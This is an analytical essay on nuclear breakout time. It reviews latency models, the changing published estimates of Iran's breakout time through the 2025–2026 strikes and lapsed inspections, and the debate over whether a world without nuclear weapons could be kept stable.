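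The distribution matters because, when work runs in parallel, a part that finishes early does not make up for one that finishes late. Suppose a weapon needs two components, and each is equally likely to take six months or twelve. Each takes nine months on average, but both are ready after six months only one time in four, so the average wait for the pair is 10.5 months. With five such components it is 11.8 months. This is one reason schedules built from average durations tend to be too short.

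Having alternatives shortens the average wait, which falls to 7.5 months if either of the two components would do. Sweeney's results for South Korea fit this pattern. Acquiring any one of three technologies (two forms of reprocessing, or commercial enrichment) would shorten the country's time to a weapon, most clearly in the case of enrichment. A former nuclear power with both enrichment plants and separated plutonium could likewise pursue both routes and use whichever finished first.

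Charlton's *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool* assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, that analysts know the network of tasks, and that they can estimate how long each task takes. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Johansen (2016), in *The Nuclear Weapons Latency Value of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, applied the tool to Iran, using the reported capacity of Iran's plants where it was known and the history of Pakistan's programme where it was not. Pakistan's pace reflects its own money, foreign help and sense of urgency, so the time estimates for individual tasks can carry the same selection bias.

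Because the tool can't be tested by experiment, Sweeney checked it against the Manhattan Project, Pakistan and South Africa. Sweeney found that A. Q. Khan, who brought centrifuge technology to Pakistan from Europe, changed the country's route to the bomb but may have made little difference to how long it took. *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case* (Nurym, 2021) later applied the tool to India's first nuclear explosion, calculating the time to get enough plutonium separately from the time to make a weapon. Such checks can catch gross errors, but they are weaker than real predictions because the modeller already knows the outcomes and every case is a country building its first bomb.

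### Can a model include politics?

Sagan's other main criticism is that technical studies treat a weapons programme as an engineering project and ignore the government running it. Wohlstetter's team assumed that any government that chose to build a bomb would have broad political support and competent organisations. Harney's schedule allowed 40 weeks to finalise the weapon design and 24 weeks to build a mock-up to check that it fitted its delivery vehicle. These are careful American habits that a hurried government might drop. In Harney's model, a first weapon took 216 weeks even with a prototype enrichment plant already in place. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is probably a "chimera", because two countries with the same technology can take very different amounts of time to build a weapon.

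Iraq's scientists and equipment were nearly the same in September 1990 as in July, but a political decision had changed both the route to a bomb and the deadline. The invasion of Kuwait made the bomb urgent, but it also led to an embargo that slowed the work by cutting off centrifuge parts Iraq still needed. A state that broke out of a disarmament treaty could face the same problem unless it had already stockpiled imported equipment or could make everything itself.

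Political factors are harder to use in a forecast. Sagan discusses Jacques Hymans's theory that highly personal dictatorships are bad at building bombs because their leaders reward loyalty over competence. Romania and Libya fit the theory, but North Korea, which Hymans also puts in this group, tested weapons in 2006 and 2009. Saddam Hussein's government was corrupt and its officials exaggerated their progress out of fear, yet inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than the CIA had thought. Applying the theory to Iraq would have led analysts to underestimate its programme even more.

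Later models have tried to include some of these factors. Elmore's *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework* (2014) simulates governments that seek weapons, others that try to stop them and many neutral ones that occasionally help. In the model, security and economic conditions affect how much a government wants a bomb, and technical progress affects its choices. This answers part of Sagan's complaint, but each added motive needs numbers that nobody has measured. Sweeney ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. Letting simulated governments choose their own route might have made some estimates more accurate, but it also required many more assumptions. In *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), Allison and Herzog model the chance that a breakout goes undetected and call their simulation "a conceptual framework, not a forecast".

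Sagan's criticism is strongest against a single score or number of months meant to apply to a country whatever its government is doing. It is weaker against an estimate that specifies a starting point, an end point and how hard the government is trying. Analysts can run a simulation once for a peacetime programme and again for an emergency, and the gap between the results is also useful.

Simulations may be more reliable for comparing policies than for predicting dates, because an error in a task's duration affects both sides of a comparison. NSSPI's *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, the project page of the Texas A&M institute where Sweeney and Charlton developed their tool, proposes using it this way in a world without nuclear weapons. Former nuclear powers would start with a very high capacity to break out, and the tool could identify which materials, plants and skills shorten the time most, so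 that inspectors could concentrate on those. But such a state would have to carry out many tasks that no country has ever done, such as reopening a closed warhead factory with retired staff. Analysts would have to estimate how long these would take from partial cases like the American pit programme.

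## Iran as a test of published breakout estimates

Iran has never built a nuclear weapon, so it is not a disarmed nuclear power, and its government denies wanting a weapon. But its programme has the longest public record of breakout estimates, and analysts made most of them while IAEA inspectors were still counting its centrifuges and weighing its uranium. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran's leaders have decided to build a weapon since 2003, so predicted breakout times can't be compared with a real one. The record does show how much the estimates changed with their assumptions, and what happened to them after the inspectors left.

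### The one-year target

In 2013, before an interim agreement froze parts of the programme, Iran needed about two to three months to produce enough material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. It was running more than 10,000 of its oldest centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one weapon if enriched further. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, promised that a final deal would extend breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year".

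Negotiators then looked for limits that would lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year. Iran had installed more than 18,000 centrifuges of its oldest model. The 2015 deal let it keep 6,104 and enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them for ten years. For fifteen years, the deal also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas. Iran agreed not to reprocess spent fuel for the same period, which blocked the plutonium route to a weapon.

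The separative work formula shows why the deal needed to cap both centrifuges and the enriched uranium stock. Iran Watch puts the output of the oldest centrifuge type at about 0.8 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them provide about 4,050 SWU. The permitted stock contains roughly 200 kg of uranium, enough for 7 or 8 kg of weapons-grade material, and Iran would have to make the rest of a 25 kg batch from natural uranium. With tails at 0.3 percent, the full batch would take about 3,900 SWU, or eleven and a half months. If Iran had enough 3.67 percent uranium for the entire batch, the same centrifuges would finish in about five months. If it had only the permitted stock but ran 10,000 centrifuges, it would need about six months.

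Supporters of the deal thought a year would give other governments time to respond. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, argued that with a short breakout time "military intervention would be the only available response". A year would leave time to try sanctions and negotiation first. According to the Arms Control Association, the realistic aim was to make breakout harder and less attractive, since no deal could make it impossible. Gary Samore, a former arms control coordinator in the Obama White House, said the negotiators also needed the one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and to American allies.

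A critique published in early 2015 by the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) disputed the value of the extra months. It argued that the United States or Israel could bomb the enrichment plants within a few weeks, so a longer warning would help only if diplomacy could persuade Iran to abandon a dash already under way, which FPRI thought unlikely. FPRI also pointed out that a cap on the stock works only while Iran keeps getting rid of what it makes. Iran could stop doing so, perhaps blaming a technical fault, and use the growing stock to extract concessions, since nobody would start a war over inaction.

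Something like this happened, though not for the reason FPRI gave. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. In January 2019, with Iran still observing the limits, the US director of national intelligence put breakout time at about a year. Iran began exceeding the limits in May 2019, telling the IAEA in advance each time and offering to return to compliance in exchange for sanctions relief. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, though it had not attempted a breakout.

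### The estimates from 2013 to 2026

In June 2022, Albright and Burkhard (2022) put the breakout time at zero in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, reasoning that Iran's 43.1 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium was already enough for a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Their institute nevertheless gave a breakout time of 12 days in September 2023, according to Bernard's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). Later figures come mainly from US intelligence. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters described the agencies' estimates of the time to a finished weapon. In August 2026, ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) and a Hebrew article on the same site gave the views of outside experts.

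| Date | Source | Estimate | End point | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Arms Control Association | 2–3 months | Material for one weapon | Over 10,000 old centrifuges; 200 kg of gas at 20 percent |
| 2015 to January 2019 | US government | About 12 months | Material for one weapon | Iran keeps to the deal's limits |
| June 2020 | Arms Control Association | 3–6 months | Material for one weapon | 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 percent; uncertain output from newer centrifuges |
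| June 2020 | Leaked Israeli assessment | 6 months; about 2 years | Material for one weapon; a bomb | Not published |
| June 2022 | Albright and Burkhard | Zero | Material for one explosive | Iran uses 60 percent uranium as it is |
| June 2022 | Albright and Burkhard | Within 6 months; 1–2 years | A test or crude weapon; missile warheads | Iran has kept some weapons skills |
| September 2023 | Albright's institute, in Bernard | 12 days | Material for one weapon | Stocks and plants as in the latest IAEA reports |
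| May 2025 | US intelligence, in the Congressional Research Service | Probably less than a week | Weapons-grade uranium for one weapon | Declared plants working |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence, in Slattery and colleagues | 3–6 months | A finished weapon | Not published |
| Mid-2025 to May 2026 | US intelligence, in Slattery and colleagues | 9–12 months | A finished weapon | Not published |
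| August 2026 | Experts quoted by ynet | Less than a year | A bomb | Much of Iran's capability survived |

The breakout estimate in the table rises from zero in 2022 to twelve days in 2023, although Iran continued to produce 60 percent uranium, because the two figures use different end points. The 2022 figure is for a weapon made from 60 percent uranium, while the 2023 figure is for the usual end point, enrichment to 90 percent. Albright and Burkhard thought in 2022 that enriching from 60 to 90 percent would take "a few weeks", so breakout time by the usual definition was still falling.

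Estimates of the time Iran would need to produce the material alone are fairly consistent when they use the same end point, and they closely track the size of its enriched uranium stock. Estimates of the time to build a weapon are harder to check because nobody has published the assumptions behind them. The Israeli estimate of two years and the American estimate of three to six months were made five years apart, and Iran's stock grew enormously in between. The agencies may also have disagreed about Iran's skill or assumed a different kind of weapon.

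Once the estimated time to a first weapon approaches zero, it can hardly fall any further, however much more material the state makes. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew from 43 kg in mid-2022 to 441 kg in June 2025, but the estimated time to a first weapon changed by a few weeks at most. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard expected Iran to need six months to produce enough material for five weapons. By 2025 Iran could have made enough for up to ten within weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Analysts could still describe the growth by reporting quantities instead of times. For example, in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) reported that Iran could produce more weapons-grade uranium than three months earlier.

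### Why zero did not mean a bomb

No Iranian weapon appeared in the three years between Albright and Burkhard's announcement that breakout time was zero and the first Israeli strikes. Their figure covered only the time needed to obtain enough fissile material for a weapon. They allowed up to six months for a crude device and a year or two for missile warheads, though analysts disagreed about how much of the weaponisation work Iran had already done.

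Iran also had reasons to wait. A single untested bomb would have been a poor deterrent, and rushing to build one would have exposed Iran to attack before the bomb was ready. Inspectors still visited the plants regularly and would probably have noticed the attempt. The Arms Control Association found no evidence before the strikes that Iran was about to build a weapon, even though Iran could have made the material for one within days.

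However, in mid-2024 US intelligence agencies dropped their longstanding statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, according to Iran Watch. They did not say that Iran had decided to build one. But a government that relied on the old statement could no longer assume that Iran still had all the non-nuclear work to do. Any secret progress on that work would have shortened the time to a weapon without changing the breakout estimate.

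### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran for twelve days and the United States struck three nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), Albright's institute concluded that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action and that Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Breakout estimates for the declared plants were therefore no longer meaningful.

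Yet US intelligence raised its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a finished weapon only from 3–6 months to 9–12 months, so the strikes added between three and nine months. The increase was probably this small because of the uranium that survived. By Iran Watch's figures, enriching enough of the 60 percent stock for one weapon takes about 112 SWU. A single group of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges, fewer than 1 percent of the number lost, could do that in about five weeks under ideal conditions.

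Iran may well have that many. Nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but idle at the time of the bombing, and idle centrifuges are more likely to survive a sudden loss of power. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran secretly made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed between that month and May 2025, it has over 1,300 others in storage.

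The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Accounts of the damage to the nuclear programme conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report from November, says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records damage in March to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant. Slattery and colleagues report that Israel hit "a number of significant nuclear facilities", including one for processing uranium, while American forces concentrated on conventional military targets. The accounts may differ mostly over what counts as major, since the enrichment plants were already wrecked.

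The American estimate did not change after two months of this war. Olivia Wales, a White House spokeswoman, said that the 2025 operation had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and that the new operation had built on that success. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argued that Iran was now less able to defend a nuclear site if it rushed for a bomb. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, was not surprised that the estimate was unchanged. As far as he knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

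Albright's institute thought the damage to weaponisation was more serious. Vilches Arguello reported in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that, more than two months into the war, the institute judged that strikes on facilities and the killing of key personnel had caused a major setback. Albright told Reuters that everyone agrees knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". This applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge to a programme under attack.

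These views can be partly reconciled, because damage to enrichment or weaponisation lengthens the total only if that track is, or becomes, the longer one. Before the strikes, enriching the uranium would have taken days, so nearly all of the three to six months must have been for other work. A two-month delay in enrichment alone would hardly have changed the total. If the agencies now think recovering and enriching the uranium takes most of a year, the deaths of weapon designers might add nothing to their estimate. If they think weaponisation takes longer, it is harder to see why the killings in 2026 didn't change the estimate, unless the range of nine to twelve months was wide enough to include the added delay.

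### Estimating without inspectors

The last reliable inventory is from 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent material. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, the source of the common figure of ten bombs. Iran Watch assumes less uranium per weapon, so by its method the same stock would be enough for thirteen.

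Since then the IAEA has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form, or where. It believes about half of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and Iran refused a request to inspect. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists other places where some of the material may be, including Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz, and Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

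Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, and said it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. If it is, and if it contains working centrifuges, Iran would have an enrichment plant with half of its most highly enriched uranium nearby. Iran says the plant was also attacked, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check this.

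Efforts to restore access have failed so far. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement ten weeks later. In 2026 inspectors have visited the undamaged Bushehr power station, which matters little for a quick breakout. By November 2026 the IAEA had gone seventeen months without checking Iran's highly enriched uranium, although its old goal was to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

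In a September statement published as the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said there was no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran replied in November that the attacks had made normal inspections impossible, and that it had no guarantee the United States would not use the findings to choose new targets. This worry has some basis, because every member of the IAEA's board can learn from inspection reports where the material is. The IAEA has asked for "incremental steps" instead of full access at once, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

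Without inspections, outsiders doing the usual calculation have to guess the starting stock, the number of centrifuges and the delay before enrichment begins. In Iran Watch's scenarios for secret plants, the time to make fuel for five weapons ranges from about two weeks to over four years. The longest time is for about 1,000 centrifuges fed with natural uranium. The official range of nine to twelve months is much narrower. The agencies may have secret information that justifies it, but nobody outside them can tell.

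### What is wrong with the measure, and why negotiators used it

Analysts often publish the worst credible case, as Albright and Burkhard do. The Arms Control Association lists the assumptions that can shorten such estimates, such as how fast Iran could rearrange its centrifuges and how many would break. The output of the oldest type of centrifuge is well known, partly because the United States reportedly runs some of its own to test its calculations, but there is no comparable public record for the newer types. A worst case is useful for deciding how often to inspect, because it shows how little time there might be. It is misleading as a forecast, because all the assumptions would have to turn out in Iran's favor.

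Other critics say the calculation concentrates on the wrong plants, since the one-year figure covered breakout at declared plants and ignored sneak-out at secret ones. FPRI argued in 2015 that Iran was unlikely to attempt breakout at Natanz, which was exposed to air strikes, and would prefer the deeply buried plant at Fordow, even if that took longer. Time matters less to a state whose centrifuges others can't find or destroy. Limiting declared plants may even make secret ones relatively more attractive. The 2015 deal tried to address this through wider inspections, but its protection against sneak-out weakened as those inspections lapsed. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) already warned in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors had become less able to detect a diversion to undeclared sites.

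Secrecy also carries risks for Iran. The June 2025 strikes showed how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme. A hidden plant might take longer to build and run, and each extra month would increase the chance that an informer or satellite imagery would reveal it.

Both supporters and opponents of the deal have complained that people confuse breakout time, which is the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, with the time needed to build one. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, said this exaggerated the danger and could help to justify a military strike. FPRI opposed the deal, and complained that almost any agreement looked good to a public that thought Iran was eight weeks from a weapon.

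Breakout time also leaves out intent. Iran's fell sharply from 2019 to 2020 with no sign that its leaders had changed their minds about building a bomb. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader and a former defence minister, said that if he could go back to the 1990s, he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. This evidence is thin, but if it is accurate, Iran has become more likely to try to build a weapon since the attacks, even though the time it would need has roughly doubled or tripled.

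Albright's Institute for Science and International Security has tried to combine these factors in a single index, *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, which gives Iran separate points for breakout time, hostile actions, hostile rhetoric, sensitive nuclear capabilities, lack of transparency, and weaponisation. In 2024 or later, a short breakout time contributed 30 of 157 points. The index at least shows that a short breakout time is only part of the threat. But adding points has the weakness that Sagan found in scores of nuclear capacity, because points for hostile rhetoric can make up for a lack of uranium.

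None of these criticisms provides a better number to put in a treaty. Negotiators in 2015 disagreed about how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran should keep, and how enriched the uranium could be. Breakout time let them compare packages that were otherwise hard to compare. Albright's institute had calculated, for instance, that 6,000 of the oldest centrifuges and a 500 kg stock of uranium would also give a breakout time of about a year. A government that wanted more centrifuges could see how much uranium it would have to give up.

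Measuring breakout only up to the point where a state has enough material for one weapon also has a practical advantage. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh gas cylinders, but they cannot inspect intentions, and a state can do much of the remaining work in small workshops that are easy to hide. The one-year target was crude, but both sides could calculate it, and quarterly reports showed whether Iran was complying with the underlying limits. A new agreement using the same measure would first need an inventory, because nobody outside Iran can now say whether the starting stock of 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is easily accessible or buried under collapsed rock.

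## Breakout time in the argument over whether zero would be stable

Negotiators in the dispute over Iran used breakout time as a target, but writers debating the abolition of nuclear weapons have mostly used it as a premise in their arguments. Those on both sides have assumed that disarmed states could rebuild within weeks or months, and have drawn opposite conclusions about whether zero, a world in which every state has eliminated its nuclear weapons, would be safe.

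The debate revived in January 2007, when four veteran American statesmen (Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn) called for a world free of nuclear weapons in the *Wall Street Journal*. President Obama endorsed the goal in Prague in April 2009. That autumn Thomas Schelling, whose work had shaped the theory of nuclear deterrence, objected in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that almost nobody had asked why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons. He noted that strategists had spent half a century studying whether deterrence was stable, and said he had seen no comparable study of a world without it.

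### Schelling's race to rearm

Schelling's argument starts from a question he asked in 1976, two years after India's first nuclear explosion, about whether India "had" the bomb. He thought it hardly mattered whether India had a finished device in store, because it had the people, laboratories and equipment to make one. He compared India to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. On this view, what matters is how many weapons a government could produce, of what yield and by what date. Disarmament pushes those dates back, but every former nuclear power could still produce weapons.

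Schelling then argued that a responsible government would keep some weapons material for a crisis and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, he wrote, and the only risk in hiding it would be a whistle-blower.

If a major war breaks out or seems likely, each government expects the others to start rebuilding nuclear weapons. The fear of finishing second is then enough reason for each to start at once, even if none of them wants the weapons for conquest.

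Schelling writes that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt." The government that finishes first could use its first weapons on its enemy's rebuilding effort and demand surrender while it makes more. It could threaten to attack unless the enemy stops and lets in inspectors, or saboteurs, to find and dismantle the programme. It could also strike the enemy's leaders. The government would see any of these actions as self-defence.

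Governments would foresee this and prepare in peacetime, with mobilisation plans ready for immediate use, lists of one another's nuclear plants to attack, and regular drills. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world", worse than the calm that then prevailed among the established nuclear powers. He thought drastic reductions made sense but objected to going to zero. He saw two ways a race to rearm might end better. Rivals might agree to build small arsenals together under the inspectors already in place, or each might deter the others by promising to match any rearmament.

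He gave only two durations. The United States had taken about five years to build its first two weapons, and India, if it disarmed, might need "a few weeks, or less", depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. The estimate for India is a guess that rests mainly on this assumption about readiness.

The argument that zero would be unstable depends on a state being able to rebuild nuclear weapons before the crisis or war that prompted it to rearm is over, though not necessarily within weeks. As Schelling pointed out, nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, and the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. Rebuilding that took several years could therefore matter in a long war. If rebuilding took only weeks, states could also race to rearm during short crises, which is why the low estimate makes zero look much less stable.

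### Bollfrass's reply

Alex Bollfrass, who was working on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, answered in December 2009 in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009). He accepts that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but doubts that a handful of weapons would be worth racing to build. He argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when it had surrounded the Confederate armies. He also argues that powers that had agreed to disarm would already believe this and would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

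Bollfrass also thinks that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. If so, a stable settlement between the two would remove most of the danger, and they would already have needed such a settlement to disarm.

The claim about hidden material roughly fits Fetter and Oelrich's estimates, in which only Russia and the United States could hide enough for hundreds of weapons. But in the same estimates France, China and Britain could each hide enough for ten or more, and a few weapons would be enough in the race Schelling describes. A state with tonnes of declared civilian plutonium would not have to hide any material.

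The historical claim overlooks that the first target Schelling had in mind was the enemy's rebuilding effort, and a few weapons might be enough to destroy a few plants. The point that relations must have been good when the treaty came into force also does little to answer Schelling, who was asking about a later time when they had broken down. Bollfrass is more persuasive in saying that a government would weigh the consequences before it rearmed. If other countries would respond with conventional war, starting first is dangerous as well as tempting, and how dangerous it is depends on whether they could act before the first weapon was ready.

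### Schell's weaponless deterrence

The journalist Jonathan Schell had used the same premise 25 years earlier to argue for abolition. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, recounts that Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government, which almost nobody wanted. In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell proposed letting states keep the means to rebuild, at a defined level of readiness. He argued that a state that broke out would gain no lasting advantage, because the states it threatened would also rebuild and restore the balance of terror. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, under which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

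*Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009) describes Schell's scheme, in which states would keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants, and could make weapons within weeks, for instance. Schell required that no attack be able to destroy a country's ability to rearm. He also thought states might keep defences against missiles and aircraft. A cheat's small, secret and untested force would then face large defences that other states had tested and deployed openly.

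The idea dates back to at least 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading nuclear plants among the main powers, so that if one seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs and would be no worse off.

Later versions specified how many weapons states could rebuild and how quickly. In 1993 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, suggested that the major powers keep a few weapons and the ability to rebuild many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 Michael Mazarr edited a book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would store their weapons in pieces and be able to reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. These states would not count as disarmed under Theodore Taylor's test for a destroyed warhead.

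### A simple race

Schelling and Schell describe the same race and disagree about how it would turn out. A small calculation helps to show what their disagreement depends on. Suppose that state A starts to rebuild and needs TA months to make its first weapon. State B notices after d months, starts immediately and needs TB months. B finishes d + TB months after A started, so A is the only nuclear power for

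monopoly = d + TB − TA

If the answer is negative, B finishes first. If the two states are equally fast, TA and TB cancel and the monopoly lasts d, however long rebuilding takes. The table gives examples in months.

| Case | TA | TB | d | A's monopoly | Warning before A's first weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and equal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow and equal | 24 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
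| Fast, B 20 percent slower | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Slow, B 20 percent slower | 24 | 28.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 23.5 |
| Slow and equal, B unaware until A finishes | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

If both states rebuild equally fast and B notices after two weeks, extending the rebuilding time from one month to two years doesn't change how long A's monopoly lasts. But it gives other governments almost two years, instead of two weeks, to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack with conventional forces. The longer warning makes Bollfrass's conventional response far more plausible.

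If B is slower by a fixed percentage, however, a longer rebuilding time leaves B further behind. A 20 percent difference puts B six days behind when rebuilding takes a month, and nearly five months behind when it takes two years.

The last row shows a successful sneak-out. B learns of the weapon only when A reveals it, so A's monopoly lasts as long as B takes to rebuild. Fetter and Oelrich had this case in mind when they wrote that a cheat would have six months to two years to exploit a secret arsenal. It is also the best argument for Schell's standby factories, because if B can rebuild in three weeks, A's monopoly lasts only three weeks even after a complete surprise.

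A slower rebuild is also much more likely to be detected before it is finished, but slowness does not by itself shorten the cheat's lead. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering A's work. A one-month dash stays hidden 90 percent of the time, but a two-year programme only 8 percent of the time. Yet if A and B can rebuild equally fast, A's average monopoly rises from just under one month with the dash to almost nine months with the two-year programme, because B may lose many months before inspectors discover A's work.

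In practice, d includes the time B takes to believe the evidence and act on it. Ford cites David Kay, a former weapons inspector, who warned that leaders tend to explain away violations when admitting them would force hard choices. Between the world wars, for example, Allied inspectors ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND researchers, wondered whether an American president would restart weapons production for anything short of an extraordinary threat if doing so might prompt countries around the world to build weapons too. Even if inspectors raised the alarm in two weeks, d could still be six months.

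The value of a monopoly depends on how many weapons A can make while it lasts. The American target for Los Alamos is at least 60 plutonium pits a year, or five a month. At that rate, A could make two or three more weapons after the first in a two-week monopoly, and about 26 in one of 5.3 months. Three dozen would take about seven months. A short lead would therefore help A more if Schelling is right that the first few weapons are enough than if Fetter and Oelrich are right that a cheat would need several dozen. If A had stored finished components, it could have dozens of weapons within days of the first, and even a short lead could be decisive on either view.

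The formula also assumes that neither side interferes with the other. If A's first weapons destroy B's plants, B may never finish and A's monopoly has no fixed end. If B bombs A's plants during the warning period, A may never finish. The RAND researchers thought prompt conventional military action was conceivable against a country like North Korea but very hard to imagine against China or Russia.

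### Ford's objections

In 2007 Christopher Ford, then a US official, told a conference in Nagasaki that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons might have to be part of deterring breakout from zero. Three years later he examined the idea at length, under the name "countervailing reconstitution", and found it full of difficulties.

Countries would rebuild at different speeds, and Ford saw no practical way to equalise them. Some warheads are much easier to reproduce than others. Russia remanufactures its warheads continually, so it can probably make far more pits a year than the United States. Legislatures and environmental rules might slow a democracy more than a dictatorship. States would also compete to rebuild faster by choosing designs that are quick to assemble or by making parts in advance. A treaty requiring equal speeds would have to regulate secret designs and military procedures.

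Even if states could at first rearm equally fast, their speeds would diverge as skills faded. By the 2000s the United States no longer knew how to make one material in its W76 warhead and had to work out the process again. A similar surprise could delay one country's rearmament by months or years while its rivals went ahead. Mazarr considered unequal reaction times perhaps the most serious problem with virtual arsenals. But he thought the slow loss of skills would be easy to manage, because a lead of a few hundred weapons would not allow a disarming first strike. Ford replied that a few hundred weapons could make a tremendous difference, depending on the target.

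Ford also doubted that the means to rebuild could survive an attack. An enemy has to find a submarine at sea before it can disable the missiles on board, but it can attack a force that exists only in pieces at the warhead store, the assembly plant, the missile depot or the port, and one success may be enough to disable the force. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested putting the facilities in deep tunnels. Ford answered that a state would have to protect the whole chain, including the transport and communications between the tunnels.

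Inspection makes this harder. The more precisely inspectors record where everything is, the better the target list a rival can draw up from their reports. Iran gave much the same reason in November 2026 for keeping inspectors away from its enriched uranium. Mazarr conceded that verification and protection trade off fairly directly, and was not sure the conflict could be resolved. In the race, more openness shortens d but makes it easier for A to stop B from finishing.

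The prospect of others rebuilding might not deter some governments. A country that fears a neighbour's tanks may prefer both countries having nuclear weapons to neither having them. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, worried about a quick land grab that ended before the victim had rebuilt. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to recover a modest piece of territory, and might not be believed. Waltz rejected Schell's slogan, arguing that only the products of factories can deter.

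Ford took the comparison with 1914 seriously, when Germany's war plan depended on mobilising before Russia could. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to fire their weapons as they reassembled them. Ford was not reassured. He argued that a government with a brief nuclear monopoly would have a strong motive to strike, whatever its doctrine, unless its rival's plants were invulnerable. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that the first forces to return to alert would steady the rest of the race to rearm. Ford replied that if nuclear forces have that effect, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them.

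A state would need regular drills to keep its plans credible, and outsiders can mistake a drill for the start of a breakout. Governments could shorten d by reacting to the first ambiguous sign, but they would risk starting a race in response to a drill. Rushed work by people who had never handled a live weapon would also increase the risk of accidents.

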